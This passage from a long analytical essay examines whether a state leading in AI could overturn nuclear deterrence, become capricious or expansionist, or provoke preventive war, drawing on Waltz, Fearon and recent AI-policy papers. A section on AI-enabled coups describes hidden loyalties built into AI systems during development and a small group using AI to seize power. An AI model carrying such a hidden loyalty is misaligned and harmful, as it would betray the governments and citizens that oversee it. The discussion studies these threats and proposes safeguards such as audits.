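Even a narrow lead might matter if AI research speeds up. Suppose it speeds up tenfold, roughly what Aschenbrenner expected. An eight-month lead is then worth 80 months of progress at the old pace, or nearly seven years. But a follower that gets the same speed-up eight months later still reaches every milestone eight months after the leader. The gap in their capabilities becomes enormous, then closes once the leader's progress slows. The gap lasts only if the follower lacks the chips for its own speed-up or the leader uses those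 eight months to hold the follower back.

Sceptics doubt that any state will gain a lasting lead. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* argues that breakaway dominance requires a breakthrough that rivals cannot soon reproduce, and that neither side is likely to get one. Part of its case is that even bullish researchers increasingly doubt a sudden take-off. That argument is weaker now that AI is speeding up its own development. But even a sudden breakthrough would have to be hard to reproduce, and the history of distillation and open-weight models gives little reason to think that American companies can stop rivals from catching up.

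Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* goes further, claiming that benchmark leads change hands every month and give no durable advantage. That may be true of individual tests, but on CAISI's combined measure the best American models have tended to stay about eight months ahead of the best Chinese ones.

Even a lasting lead in AI models has to become military strength. In *Engines of Power* (2023), the political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe argue, mainly from the case of electricity, that a general-purpose technology changes warfare broadly but after long delays, largely by raising productivity across the economy. They also argue that it favours militaries with a strong industrial base to draw on. If AI follows the same pattern, an eight-month lead at the frontier matters less than a decade spent getting AI into shipyards, logistics and maintenance. In testimony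 that Brookings published in April 2026, Kyle Chan argued that computing power would give the United States a decisive advantage if the only race were to AGI, but that China concentrates on efficient models, adoption and putting AI into physical machines.

AI can do some of the work of adopting AI, whereas electricity could not help engineers redesign their factories. Anthropic expects states to field new capabilities in targeting, hacking and drone swarms "in weeks, not years". This seems right for hacking, where the finished product is software, but much less likely for anything that a shipyard or a rocket company has to build. That includes most of what a state needs to overcome a nuclear deterrent.

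The leading state might not know when it had pulled far enough ahead to act unchecked. *Superpowers and AGI*, an August 2026 paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, divides the competition into four phases but says they may blur if AGI does not arrive as a discrete event that governments can observe. A president would then have to decide whether to act on an advantage that advisers could not date or measure, against a rival that might be closer than it looked.

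So far the record fits diffusion better than a runaway lead, since a large advantage in chips has produced a gap of months. However, the runaway argument is about what happens when AI does most AI research. People did most of it during this period, so the next year or two should be more informative than the last five.

### What AI would have to do to a nuclear deterrent

In a footnote to his 2000 essay, Waltz wrote that countries reach nuclear parity when they have second-strike forces, even if those forces differ in number or quality. A state with a few dozen warheads that would survive an attack can deter one with thousands. To overturn this parity, a state leading in AI would have to remove nearly all of a rival's ability to retaliate, however far ahead it was in everything else.

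In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, the former White House technology official Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment describe three ways AI might achieve this. The leading state could find and destroy all of its rival's weapons at once, disable the networks through which the rival orders a launch, or intercept whatever the rival fired. Any combination of these would also work, as long as almost nothing got through.

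Submarines are the hardest to find. Seawater blocks radar, sound travels through it unreliably, and modern boats are so quiet that they sometimes collide. AI could combine faint clues from sonar, magnetic sensors that detect steel hulls, and satellites that spot surface wakes. Underwater drones could then follow any submarine detected. The defender could jam these sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater speakers. It could also keep its boats near home, where its own sensors and patrols protect them, as Russia and China generally do. One boat may carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one boat could ruin the attack. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable second-strike forces for at least 20 years.

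Mobile missiles look more vulnerable. Russia and China carry some of theirs on large trucks, and the United States already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can read. AI is good at sorting through such data, and it could shrink the area that an attacker would have to search and bombard. But the defender can respond cheaply by hanging netting over roads, building decoy trucks or driving faster, none of which requires advanced AI.

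Winter-Levy sees command systems as the most plausible route, but also the most uncertain. AI-assisted hackers might blind a rival's early warning or delay its orders, which would give more time to attack the weapons themselves. They could do little about bunkers 700 metres underground. Silencing the leadership would not necessarily prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister with instructions to follow if Britain has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system, Perimeter, to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead.

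All of this would have to work within minutes on the first attempt, without a rehearsal. An attacker can't test its malware on the real Chinese launch network, because the test might look like the start of a war. Lalwani asks how a president would respond if told that an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty. Edward Geist of RAND gives a reason to doubt such a claim. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes his view that AI, by making deception more effective, may help the side hiding its weapons at least as much as the side looking for them.

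Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, makes the best case that a lead in AI could leave one state unchecked. He argues that cost has been the main obstacle to a disarming strike, and that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper by automating design, testing and paperwork. The leading state could then afford dense constellations of radar and laser satellites to search the oceans, drones to trail the submarines they found, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

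His central idea is the cost-exchange ratio, or how much one side must spend to counter each weapon the other adds. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the side relying on interceptors loses the spending contest. If AI cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000 and the missile still cost $1 million, the advantage would reverse.

But going from $10 million to $100,000 requires a hundredfold cut. The tenfold cut that Pimpale forecasts would only make the two prices equal. Even a tenfold cut looks hard to achieve on his own evidence. At the two launch companies whose accounts he examines, research and overheads made up about half to two thirds of spending, so eliminating them would reduce costs by a factor of two or three. The rest would have to come from lower production costs. Pimpale expects savings there, since much of the price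 of a component such as a satellite's star tracker pays for design and testing, but he doesn't show that they would be large enough.

Pimpale also assumes that the rival's costs stay the same. A rival eight months behind in AI would get similar savings eight months later, when most of the leader's satellites were still on the ground. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of its radar constellation only in 2028. Pimpale's scenario therefore requires either a lead of several years or a way to keep rivals from using comparable AI at all. The current lead is shorter than that and does not prevent rivals from using comparable AI.

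A state may not need to be able to destroy all of a rival's nuclear warheads to gain leverage. Most academic specialists think that destroying 90% of them achieves little, because the remaining 10% would still devastate the attacker. But American policy has long favored damage limitation, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. A government that holds this view might make bolder threats even with an imperfect capability, and a rival would have to take them seriously.

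Winter-Levy argues that a temporary but dangerous window could also open whenever AI progress turns into military advantage faster than a threatened state adapts. The most dangerous advance would probably be better analysis of intelligence that the leader already collects. A rival can see thousands of new satellites and respond to them, but it may not notice that the leader has become much better at reading old images. The leader might then have something close to a disarming capability for a few months without the rival knowing.

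States may act on these worries well before anyone could carry out such a strike. Horowitz (2026) suggests in the *Texas National Security Review* that nuclear-armed states with less confidence in their second-strike forces are more likely to integrate AI in ways that let a crisis escalate at machine speed.

A state that leads in AI might try to bypass a rival's nuclear deterrent by using economic pressure or cyberattacks. Such attempts have a poor record against nuclear-armed states. Winter-Levy points out that the United States and South Korea have a combined economy about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's and still can't make North Korea give up what it cares about most. AI could widen economic gaps further, but a government that fears for its survival can still threaten nuclear war.

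AI seems more likely to weaken nuclear deterrence slightly than to end it within the next several years. This assumes that AI progress stays slow enough for rivals to respond. A superintelligence might also find methods of detection that nobody has thought of, but it would still have to build the systems and persuade a president to risk the country's survival on them.

### The gap that makes balancing futile

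William Wohlforth argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999) that states balance against a stronger power only until its lead grows too large. He defined unipolarity as a structure in which one state is too strong for the others to counterbalance. In such a structure, a challenger would spend heavily on arms and alliances and still fall short, so most states would do better to cooperate with the leader or stay out of its way. A rising power in Europe or Asia would also alarm its neighbours, who might balance against it before it could challenge the United States.

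On this view, trying to stay slightly ahead could be the more dangerous policy, because it leaves rivals a reason to keep competing. Many arguments for a large AI lead use the same logic. If China concluded that it could never catch up, it might accept terms, as Aschenbrenner and Amodei hoped.

But superiority strategies need to cross a higher threshold than Wohlforth's. By his measure, the United States had already passed his threshold in 1999, yet it still could not dictate to Russia or China. A state too weak to match the leader can still refuse its demands if it has a second-strike force. An AI lead of two or three years might make it futile for China to try to equal American power and still leave it dangerous for Washington to threaten the Chinese government's survival.

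Supporters of a superiority strategy therefore have to choose between a modest lead and a decisive one. A lead of months can help American companies sell their products, make networks harder to hack and perhaps allow some caution about safety. China would keep its nuclear deterrent and its own AI industry, so it could still check American power, but the rivalry that the strategy is meant to end would continue. The settlement that Aschenbrenner described requires a lead large enough to defeat a nuclear-armed state.

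Goldstein and Salib (2025) describe two similar possibilities in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*. If deterrence survives AGI, the winner of the race cannot rule the loser, and if it fails, the danger is grave whoever wins. A commanding lead falls between these cases, because countries without nuclear weapons would still have little protection beyond the leader's restraint. The closer a strategy comes to achieving decisive superiority, the fewer states could stop the leader.

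## Would a well-meaning AI leader without rivals become capricious and expansive?

Waltz doubted that a state no other state could stop would behave well, even if its leaders had good intentions. He expected its policy to become capricious, driven more by domestic politics and its leaders' moods than by events abroad. He also expected it to become expansive, taking on more and more aims in other countries. Neither requires malice, which here means a wish to harm or dominate others. The evidence is fairly good for caprice and mixed for expansion. The case for expecting malice depends mostly on how AI affects the leading state's own institutions.

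### Policy without a threat

Waltz began with the Cold War, when the United States faced the same threat for almost half a century and so kept much the same policy. Other countries could rely on American protection because protecting them seemed to make the United States safer too. Then the Soviet Union collapsed. Colin Powell, then the top US military officer, said in 1991 that he was "running out of demons" and was down to Fidel Castro and Kim Il Sung.

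A state without rivals can pursue almost any foreign policy without risking its survival, so its government can no longer set priorities by asking which danger is greatest. Waltz expected domestic politics and national ambition to set them instead, so that a dominant power acts abroad "only when the spirit moves it".

Waltz's example was Bosnia. Yugoslavia broke up in the early 1990s and genocidal war followed. The killing had gone on for about three years before the United States acted, and on Waltz's account it did so only after Senator Robert Dole moved to make Bosnia an issue in the coming presidential election. He argued that Washington acted to preserve its leadership in Europe, since the war did not threaten American security.

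Many people would criticise the Americans for intervening too late, rather than for intervening at all. The UN Security Council had authorised the bombing, which helped to end the war within months. An unchecked state can therefore be capricious in what it neglects as well as in where it interferes. Weaker countries find both hard to plan around, because neither the victims nor the attackers can tell whether the leading state will intervene.

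One case is weak support for a general mechanism, and Waltz's own essay contains counterexamples. He recalls that British prime minister Stanley Baldwin said his party would have lost the next election if he had called for rearmament against Germany in 1935. He also writes that Germany before 1914, responding to domestic interests, followed policies bound to frighten both Britain and Russia. Domestic politics steered both governments even though they faced powerful rivals. America's allies also did not always find its Cold War policy constant. Western Europeans began to doubt in the 1950s that the United States would risk its own cities for theirs, and Japan had similar worries after President Carter moved to withdraw troops from South Korea.

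So "constancy of threat produces constancy of policy" is too strong. The more modest claim that states with rivals suffer for bad policy holds up better. Germany suffered for frightening its neighbours, and Britain for rearming late. A state without rivals can persist in the same kind of mistake for years because nobody can exploit it. This claim predicts that an unchecked state will get less correction when it acts foolishly, and that an AI leader with decisive superiority would get the least, but it doesn't predict more frequent changes of course.

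### What AI would change

AI could make it easier to act on a passing impulse. The risk to American soldiers was a large part of why the United States hesitated over Bosnia. Drones and cyberattacks put few of the attacker's own people in danger, so a president could use them for weaker reasons and voters would have less cause to object.

A military operation also needs many people to go along with it. Officers plan it, analysts find the targets, legislators fund it, and allies often lend their airfields. Any of them may refuse, stall or talk to a journalist. If AI systems did most of this work, a US president could launch an operation on a change of mood before anyone had time to argue.

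Fear of retaliation would still restrain the leader in dealing with nuclear-armed countries. Evidence on submarines and mobile missiles suggests that AI probably won't remove that fear within the next several years. Countries without nuclear weapons lack this protection, so they would be the first to face capricious treatment.

AI might also improve a government's judgement. A president with excellent forecasts of how wars would go might start fewer foolish ones. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei imagines AI acting as a "virtual Bismarck" that advises a state on strategy, though he lists this among the tools that could help someone seize power. Better advice would help most where leaders misjudge how to achieve their goals. It would help much less in cases like Bosnia, where American leaders knew roughly what was happening but did not care enough to act until an election approached.

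### From good causes to more causes

A state that defines justice to its own liking may decide that it can choose other countries' governments. Waltz quotes a senior official on a debate within the Reagan administration about whether it had the right to dictate another country's form of government. "The bottom line was yes," the official said, if that government was undemocratic. During the Vietnam War, Secretary of State Dean Rusk said that the United States could not be secure until the "total international environment is ideologically safe", a goal that would always give it another government to correct.

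Some arguments for democratic superiority in AI are similarly open-ended. Amodei wants democratic intelligence services to use AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". He also raises the possibility, without fully committing to it, that after powerful AI arrives autocracy is "simply not a form of government that people can accept". He makes the humane argument that an autocrat with AI soldiers and surveillance might be impossible to overthrow, so the people living under one could lose their freedom for good. Amodei's plans rely on containment and incentives, and he doesn't propose invading anyone. But a later government that accepted his reasoning and had no rival to fear would always have an argument for changing other countries' regimes.

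Safety could become a second open-ended cause. If the leader concluded that a careless AI project anywhere could endanger everyone, it would want to monitor every large data centre in the world and shut some of them down. Aschenbrenner's proposed rules against the spread of superintelligence would require something like this. The leader could end up with inspectors, informants and a willingness to use force in dozens of countries, even if nobody wanted an empire.

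Fear of other countries' AI is probably the best reason to expect an AI leader to expand more than the United States did in the 1990s. The United States could then treat most foreign troubles as optional, but a leader with this fear would see very few that way. It would also still have a threat to concentrate on, so its policy might be steadier than Waltz's mechanism implies while reaching much further.

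### The American record of using force

In his newsletter Nonzero in February 2026, the American journalist Robert Wright questioned the assumption that the United States would behave well. He set aside the usual worry that racing is reckless and asked whether American dominance would be good if the race succeeded. He granted for the sake of argument that China's authoritarian system makes a Chinese victory especially worrying, then asked why an American victory should not also be worrying, in a different way.

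As evidence, Wright listed US attacks on other countries that he considered clear violations of the UN Charter. Since 1979 the United States had invaded Grenada, Panama and Iraq, bombed Serbia, and killed Iran's top military commander in an air strike in Iraq. In Donald Trump's second term it had attacked Iran and invaded Venezuela within about eight months, and it was massing forces for a possible second attack on Iran. Wright left out cases he thought were legally arguable, such as Libya in 2011, and counted economic pressure on Cuba and Iran separately. By his account, China last attacked another country in 1979, when its troops entered Vietnam and left a month later. He asked which of the two countries a visitor from another planet would trust less with power over the whole world.

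The comparison depends heavily on its start date. China's last invasion was in 1979, and a list that began in 1950 would include its entry into the Korean War and its 1962 war with India. Wright's measure also excludes conduct short of invading a recognised state, such as China's deadly 1988 clash with Vietnam over reefs in the Spratly Islands and its military pressure on Taiwan.

A bigger problem with the comparison is that China has never been unchecked. For most of this period it could not send large forces far from its borders, and the American navy patrolled nearby waters. China's restraint may reflect its character, its weakness or both. We therefore can't conclude from the record Wright cites that a dominant China would be gentler than a dominant United States. The record does support his narrower claim that good institutions at home have not kept the United States from attacking countries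 that could not stop it.

Wright's list does not show that the United States became more warlike after losing its rival. Of his seven clear violations, two took place in the roughly 13 years before the Soviet collapse and five in the 34 years after it, or about one every six or seven years in both periods. The United States also intervened in many countries earlier in the Cold War. Waltz himself recalls that it sent 23,000 troops to the Dominican Republic within a week and undermined Salvador Allende, the elected president of Chile, without openly using force. In Noema's *America Is In A Late Republic Stage Like Rome*, the historian Niall Ferguson says that the United States never stopped exercising power "in the classical sense" after 1945.

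Losing a rival removes some of a superpower's motives for intervention and expansion, as well as an obstacle to them. American leaders moved against Allende because they feared communism, and without the Soviet Union they might have cared much less who governed Chile.

But counting violations treats the capture of Grenada and the conquest of Iraq as equal. In *Unrest Assured*, Nuno Monteiro counted years at war instead and found that the United States fought in 13 of the first 22 years after the Cold War, a much higher share than in its earlier history. The 2003 invasion of Iraq would also have been far more dangerous with a Soviet army nearby and a Soviet government supporting Baghdad.

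Other evidence points towards restraint. The American armed forces shrank from about two million people in 1990 to 1.4 million in 2000, and the United States annexed no territory. It had also shown restraint earlier, when it alone had the atomic bomb. The record as a whole gives little reason to expect a programme of conquest, but it does suggest that an unchecked democracy will fight more and longer wars against weak opponents, often for reasons it considers good.

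### Would abundance remove the motive?

Supporters of a superiority strategy can reply that AI would make conquest pointless. States used to seize land, mines and trade routes because these made them rich. Amodei has suggested that powerful AI could bring sustained growth of 10 to 20% a year, and a country growing that fast would have little to gain from seizing its neighbours' land.

This is a good reply to the fear of plunder. It is a weaker reply to the mechanism Waltz described, because the United States intervened in Bosnia over an election and its standing in Europe, not for money. Economic growth would leave both motives intact, and a richer state can afford to take up more causes.

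Abundance would also depend on things that remain scarce. In an October 2026 essay for *Foreign Affairs*, the historian Niall Ferguson, the Oxford doctoral researcher Lisa Klaassen and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt argue that software escaped the politics of scarcity for several decades because copying it cost almost nothing, and that AI has brought those politics back. Advanced models need energy, critical minerals, the best chips and huge amounts of capital. Some of the minerals come from Congo and Indonesia, and the chips still depend on Taiwan. An AI leader might lose interest in farmland but come to care a great deal about who governs those places.

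The essay also describes expansion without military force. Any country that runs its public services on a foreign model depends on a supplier that could raise the price or cut off access overnight. Washington and Beijing can create this dependence without coercing anybody or even trying to build alliances. The essay compares the American case to the British Empire, which one Victorian historian thought Britain had acquired "in a fit of absence of mind". A country with good intentions could gain this kind of influence, which is much more likely than conquest.

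### Whether overextension would stop it

Waltz expected a dominant power's many tasks abroad to eventually exhaust it. He cites a study of 336 political systems by Ted Robert Gurr, who concluded that empires decay mainly because concentrated power leads to its misuse. If this is right, an unchecked leader would eventually face checks, which would partly remedy the problem the objection raises.

Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt apply the same idea to AI. Infobae's *China, Estados Unidos y la carrera por un nuevo tipo de imperio* (2026) summarises their argument that empires seldom fall to an outside enemy, and more often fall because defending what they hold uses up their money, the consent of the people they govern or the loyalty of their elites. The three think AI has sped up the familiar sequence of expansion, overextension, strain and collapse, which used to take a century or more.

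They expect money to be the tightest limit. They argue that a great power can manage only two of three things: technological leadership, strategic commitments around the world and generous welfare at home. In 2024 the US government already spent more on interest (about $881 billion) than on defence (about $874 billion). They see a precedent in HMS *Dreadnought*, the British battleship of 1906. It was so much better than earlier ships that it made Britain's own large fleet obsolete, which gave Germany a chance to compete from a nearly fresh start. British naval spending roughly doubled between 1900 and 1914, while the government was also introducing old-age pensions.

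The economist Andrew Watt objects that debts in a country's own currency are not a crushing burden on a state that issues that currency. He separates financial claims from real resources, and argues that the interest bill matters less than whether the United States has enough electricity, engineers and factories for everything it wants to do at once. The American government also isn't paying for most of the AI race, and private investors can lose their money without the Treasury having to cut pensions. Segal reports that private American investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while Washington put about $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year.

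The analogy also fits poorly with a leader that has no rivals. *Dreadnought* was expensive because Germany was building battleships too, and the *Foreign Affairs* essay is about two competing AI empires. A leader that had beaten its rival could stop racing. It would still have to pay for its commitments abroad, but AI might make those cheaper as well, if drones replaced garrisons and software replaced colonial officials. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), Ferguson writes that only financial and physical constraints now limit the AI races. An AI that made force and administration cheap would loosen those constraints.

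So the cost of empire affects the two halves of Waltz's prediction in opposite ways. If AI makes empire cheap, the leader will expand more easily and last longer. If empire stays expensive, overextension will probably bring the leader down eventually, as it has others, but a country it controlled would get little comfort from knowing that the leader would run out of money in thirty years.

### More weight on elections, courts and norms

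Once other states can no longer restrain the leader, only its own citizens and institutions can. They have had some success. American voters turned against the wars in Vietnam and Iraq, and Congress eventually cut off money for fighting in Indochina. Journalists exposed abuses the government wanted to hide. A supporter of a superiority strategy can fairly say that nothing comparable would restrain the Chinese Communist Party.

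These checks work slowly, however, and much of their force comes from casualties and spending, which AI could reduce. Voters turned against Vietnam and Iraq as American soldiers died. Congress can stop a war by refusing to fund it, but a cheap campaign might need no new money. American courts protect people's rights at home but usually avoid ruling on whether a war is lawful. Elections can also encourage war, since voters can reward a president for starting a popular one.

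Norms may be a stronger restraint. Most American officials would refuse to take part in a massacre, and a democracy's citizens would be horrified to learn of one. But liberal norms protect less against expansion through well-intentioned interference, because many liberals approve of such interference.

Amodei would let democracies use AI for national defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He rules out a democracy using mass surveillance or mass propaganda against its own people. But The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* notes that he considers the same kinds of tools legitimate against autocracies abroad. A government could therefore follow his rule and still treat foreigners as capriciously as it liked.

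### How AI could weaken the checks at home

An AI that could defeat foreign armies could also weaken the institutions meant to control it. Katzke and Futerman (2024) make this argument in *The Manhattan Trap* to people who want the United States to race for superintelligence in order to protect democracy. If the technology is powerful enough to overwhelm China's armed forces, they reason, then whoever controls it, perhaps a company, a project leader or part of the national security establishment, has an equally decisive advantage over everyone else in America. Liberal democracy would then depend on the goodwill and competence of a handful of people.

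Aschenbrenner had hoped to rely instead on the "wisdom of the Framers", meaning the constitutional checks the founders designed. Katzke and Futerman doubt that these would hold, drawing on the political theorist Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh. Deudney and Singh place liberal democracy in an older republican tradition, which protects the public by limiting despotic power. Superintelligence might be too powerful for any limits to be credible. The best available result would then be an enlightened despot, which the founders were trying to avoid.

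The argument does not adequately explain why power over other countries would become power at home. The American military could already defeat any group of citizens, but it has never overthrown the government. A general who ordered a coup would need thousands of soldiers to obey, and most would not. A weapon that is decisive abroad becomes a danger at home only if a few people can use it without much help.

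Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) supply this missing step in *AI-enabled coups*. They point out that even dictators depend on others today, because armies need soldiers and governments need civil servants. AI that outperforms top experts in areas such as weapons development, strategy and hacking could remove that dependence. Forethought's newsletter version of the paper says that heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects are the most likely to attempt a coup, and warns that one could happen even in established democracies.

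AI could help a leader or small group seize power in three ways. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to that leader alone. Someone could build a hidden loyalty into an AI system during development, and the government could then deploy the system across the armed forces without knowing about that loyalty. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to gain power until nobody could resist them.

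In an interview with Wiblin (2025), *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*, Davidson also considers a takeover by an elected leader who uses AI to dismantle checks and balances from within. This route seems more plausible in an old democracy than a military coup, since it starts from lawful authority and can proceed by small steps.

Amodei agrees with much of this, although he leads a company that wants democracies to be ahead. He ranks democracies with advanced AI second, after the Chinese Communist Party, among the actors that might misuse it to seize power, and he also lists AI companies. Democracies normally have safeguards against turning their armies and spies on their own people. AI tools need so few operators that they could get around those safeguards, some of which he thinks are already eroding. His main worry about autonomous weapons is that there may be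 too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could run an army of drones. As an example of how old laws could fail, he says that recording every public conversation in the country would probably not violate the American constitution. Until recently the recordings would have been useless because nobody could listen to them all, but AI could.

Davidson and his co-authors propose sensible remedies. They want AI developers to enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share access to the most capable ones with several parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one independent supplier. Katzke and Futerman suggest that an AI system should put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, much as a soldier should refuse an illegal order. If engineers could make that reliable, AI might be a better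 check than soldiers, because nobody could frighten or bribe it. The independent evaluators that Amodei wants inside AI companies could look for some of these problems, though he proposed them to monitor safety practices rather than presidents.

A race for decisive superiority discourages several of these measures. Sharing access and using several suppliers make secrets harder to keep. Katzke and Futerman expect a racing government to develop superintelligence quickly, secretly and without public input, which is a poor way to design new constitutional checks. A slower pace would help, and Amodei now gives public deliberation as one reason for slowing down. But Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said, according to Wright, that people will probably need superintelligence to work out how to govern it. If Davidson and his co-authors are right about coups, waiting until then would be too late,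 because the people who controlled the system could decide whether to accept its advice.

None of this shows that a well-meaning leader would become malicious. Waltz gave no mechanism for that, and the American record contains little evidence of it. The more realistic danger is that the well-meaning people lose power to a usurper or to an elected successor with worse intentions. The likelihood of this is hard to estimate because nobody has yet staged an AI-enabled coup, coups in long-established democracies are very rare, and the argument relies on reasoning about AI systems that don't fully exist.

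A dictator's rise to power would have worse consequences in a world with only one AI power. When Germany fell to a dictator in 1933, other countries were still strong enough to defeat him. If a dictator took over a country with decisive AI superiority, its citizens might be unable to remove him, and no foreign army would be strong enough to do so.

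## Would rivals use sabotage or force to stop the leader in time?

Rivals have their best chance of stopping a state before it gains decisive AI superiority. They could hack its AI projects, damage its data centres or go to war. These would be preventive actions, taken to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. A state seeking superiority therefore has to get through a period when it is visibly pulling ahead and other states can still sabotage or attack it.

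Political scientists can explain why a sensible government might start such a fight even if it expected no attack. Whether the explanation fits AI depends on how large and sudden a shift in power the rival expects, how well an attack would work, and what the rival would lose by attacking.

### Why a promise of restraint may not be enough

War is wasteful, so two governments that agree about who is stronger should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that one reason they sometimes fail is that neither can make the other keep its word. A state that is about to become much stronger can promise not to exploit its new strength, but nothing will hold it to that promise later, so a weakening rival may attack while it still has a decent chance of winning. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

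In Waltz's account, weaker states worry because they cannot know how a dominant power will behave. In Fearon's model, the problem remains even though the two governments understand each other's motives perfectly. Even without expecting an invasion, the weakening state fears "the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger. For China, that peace might involve one concession after another on Taiwan, trade or its own AI programme. Good intentions in Washington would be of limited help, because even a well-meaning government tends to press for what it wants when it can get it.

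German and Austrian leaders had this kind of fear in 1914. Russian military power was growing, and a stronger Russia could push harder in the Balkans and endanger the Austro-Hungarian Empire. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but Fearon thinks the promise was too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing. The fear made Berlin much more willing to risk war, though Fearon doesn't claim that it caused the First World War by itself.

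A small calculation, adapted from his model, shows what the decision turns on. A leader and a rival are in dispute over something worth 1 a year. The rival values next year at a fraction d of this year. If it attacks now, it wins the whole prize for good with probability p and pays a one-off cost c, so attacking is worth

p/(1 − d) − c

If it waits, its chance of success falls by s. The most the leader can offer this year is the whole prize, worth 1. From next year the leader will concede only enough to keep the rival from fighting at its new, worse odds, which may be nothing at all. Waiting is therefore worth at most

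1 + d · max(0, (p − s)/(1 − d) − c)

With d = 0.9, owning the prize for ever is worth 10. Suppose the rival's chance of success today is 40%.

| Fall in the rival's chance (s) | Cost of attacking (c) | Value of attacking now | Value of waiting, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 3 | 3.25 |
| 0.35 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

In the first case, the rival's chance is about to drop from 40% to 5%, and it attacks. Even if the leader handed over the entire prize this year, waiting would not be worthwhile for the rival, because by next year it would be too weak to demand anything. In the second case, the drop is small, and the leader can prevent an attack with generous concessions. Concessions can work only up to a drop of about eight percentage points. In the third case, the rival faces the same drop as in the first, but attacking costs so much that it waits anyway. With a drop that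 large, attacking is no longer worthwhile once it costs 3, or 30% of everything at stake.

Robert Powell showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that bargaining breaks down when power shifts within one period by more than the two sides would save by not fighting. Suppose war between two patient states would destroy a fifth of what they are fighting over. The weakening state prefers to fight if its chance of winning is about to drop by more than 25 percentage points. If the war would destroy half, no shift is large enough to make it prefer fighting. Speed also matters, because a large shift spread over many periods may not cross the threshold in any of them.

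Fearon noted that a rising state can have reason to limit or give away some of its new strength to avoid being attacked. Thomas Chadefaux's *Bargaining over power* (2011) extended this idea with a model in which shifts in power never cause war as long as countries can negotiate over what makes them powerful, for example by creating demilitarised zones or dropping an arms programme. In AI, the equivalent would be a deal over chips or the pace of development. A superiority strategy mostly rules out such a deal. Aschenbrenner and Amodei both proposed to share the benefits of AI with rivals that accepted their terms, but neither proposed to share the strength itself during the race.

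Governments may also go to war because they disagree about who is stronger. Before Japan attacked in 1904, Russian leaders refused to compromise because they were almost certain that they could beat Japan and assumed that it would not dare to fight. The Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at about fifty-fifty if it struck immediately. Fearon points out that Japan could not have corrected Russia's mistake without revealing how it planned to win.

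AI involves a lot of this kind of private information. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence, notes that satellites can show roughly how big a data centre is but not which algorithms run inside it. Outsiders will know even less if companies keep their best models to themselves for longer. China could misjudge how close an American project was to success, and Washington could dismiss a sincere Chinese warning as a bluff.

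### The case for racing is also a case for attacking

Katzke and Futerman argue that the case for racing undermines itself. Its supporters assume that superintelligence would be decisive even against nuclear powers, and that governments are rational and understand this, since otherwise there would be nobody to race against. But a Chinese government that believed the same things would regard an American project as a threat to its survival. *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (AI Frontiers, 2025), a shorter version of the argument, says Chinese planners would have to "accept permanent subordination to US power" or take military action.

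Thousands of American nuclear warheads might not deter China from attacking. Katzke and Futerman accept that an all-out nuclear war would be as bad for China as American superintelligence, but they think Chinese leaders might gamble on a limited attack, using hackers, conventional weapons or conceivably a small nuclear weapon, and hope that the war stayed limited too. The attack would have to come before the American project succeeded, because China could not deter a United States that had a decisive advantage.

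They allow three exceptions, in which the United States could race without much risk of a great-power war:

- China has not grasped what superintelligence could do. In that case, they reply, China isn't racing and the United States has no reason to race either.
- The United States hides how far it has got. They consider this unlikely, because a project of this size would leave traces in electricity use, supply chains and the movements of well-known researchers.
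- China thinks its own chances of winning are good enough that it would rather compete than fight. This would require a very close race, so American developers would have no spare months in which to be careful.

Their answer to the first exception is a little hasty, since a government might want a head start precisely because it expects its rival to wake up later. The third exception is the most important today, because Chinese models are months behind American ones and Chinese companies have good reason to think they can keep up. If that expectation is what restrains Beijing, the danger of an attack is low now but would grow as a superiority strategy succeeded. Under the tighter chip controls that Anthropic wants, the third exception would no longer apply to China.

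Katzke and Futerman also describe a dilemma over secrecy. If Chinese spies can steal American research and models, China keeps pace and the United States gains little by racing. The Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union despite wartime security. If the spies can't steal them, China may turn to force. Very strict secrecy would also concentrate the work in a few guarded places, making it easier to destroy in one strike.

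China has far fewer advanced chips than the United States, so it might fall behind even if it stole copies of the best American models. A government with no spies inside the American project would lack the evidence to justify a war.

Nevertheless, the argument works against anyone who believes both that AI will break nuclear deterrence and that racing to build it is safe. Aschenbrenner's strategy comes closest to combining these beliefs. The argument does not show that an attack is likely, because its premises might be false. It is weak against people who expect deterrence to survive and want only a commanding lead, unless Chinese leaders expect a worse outcome.

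### Sabotage as a form of deterrence

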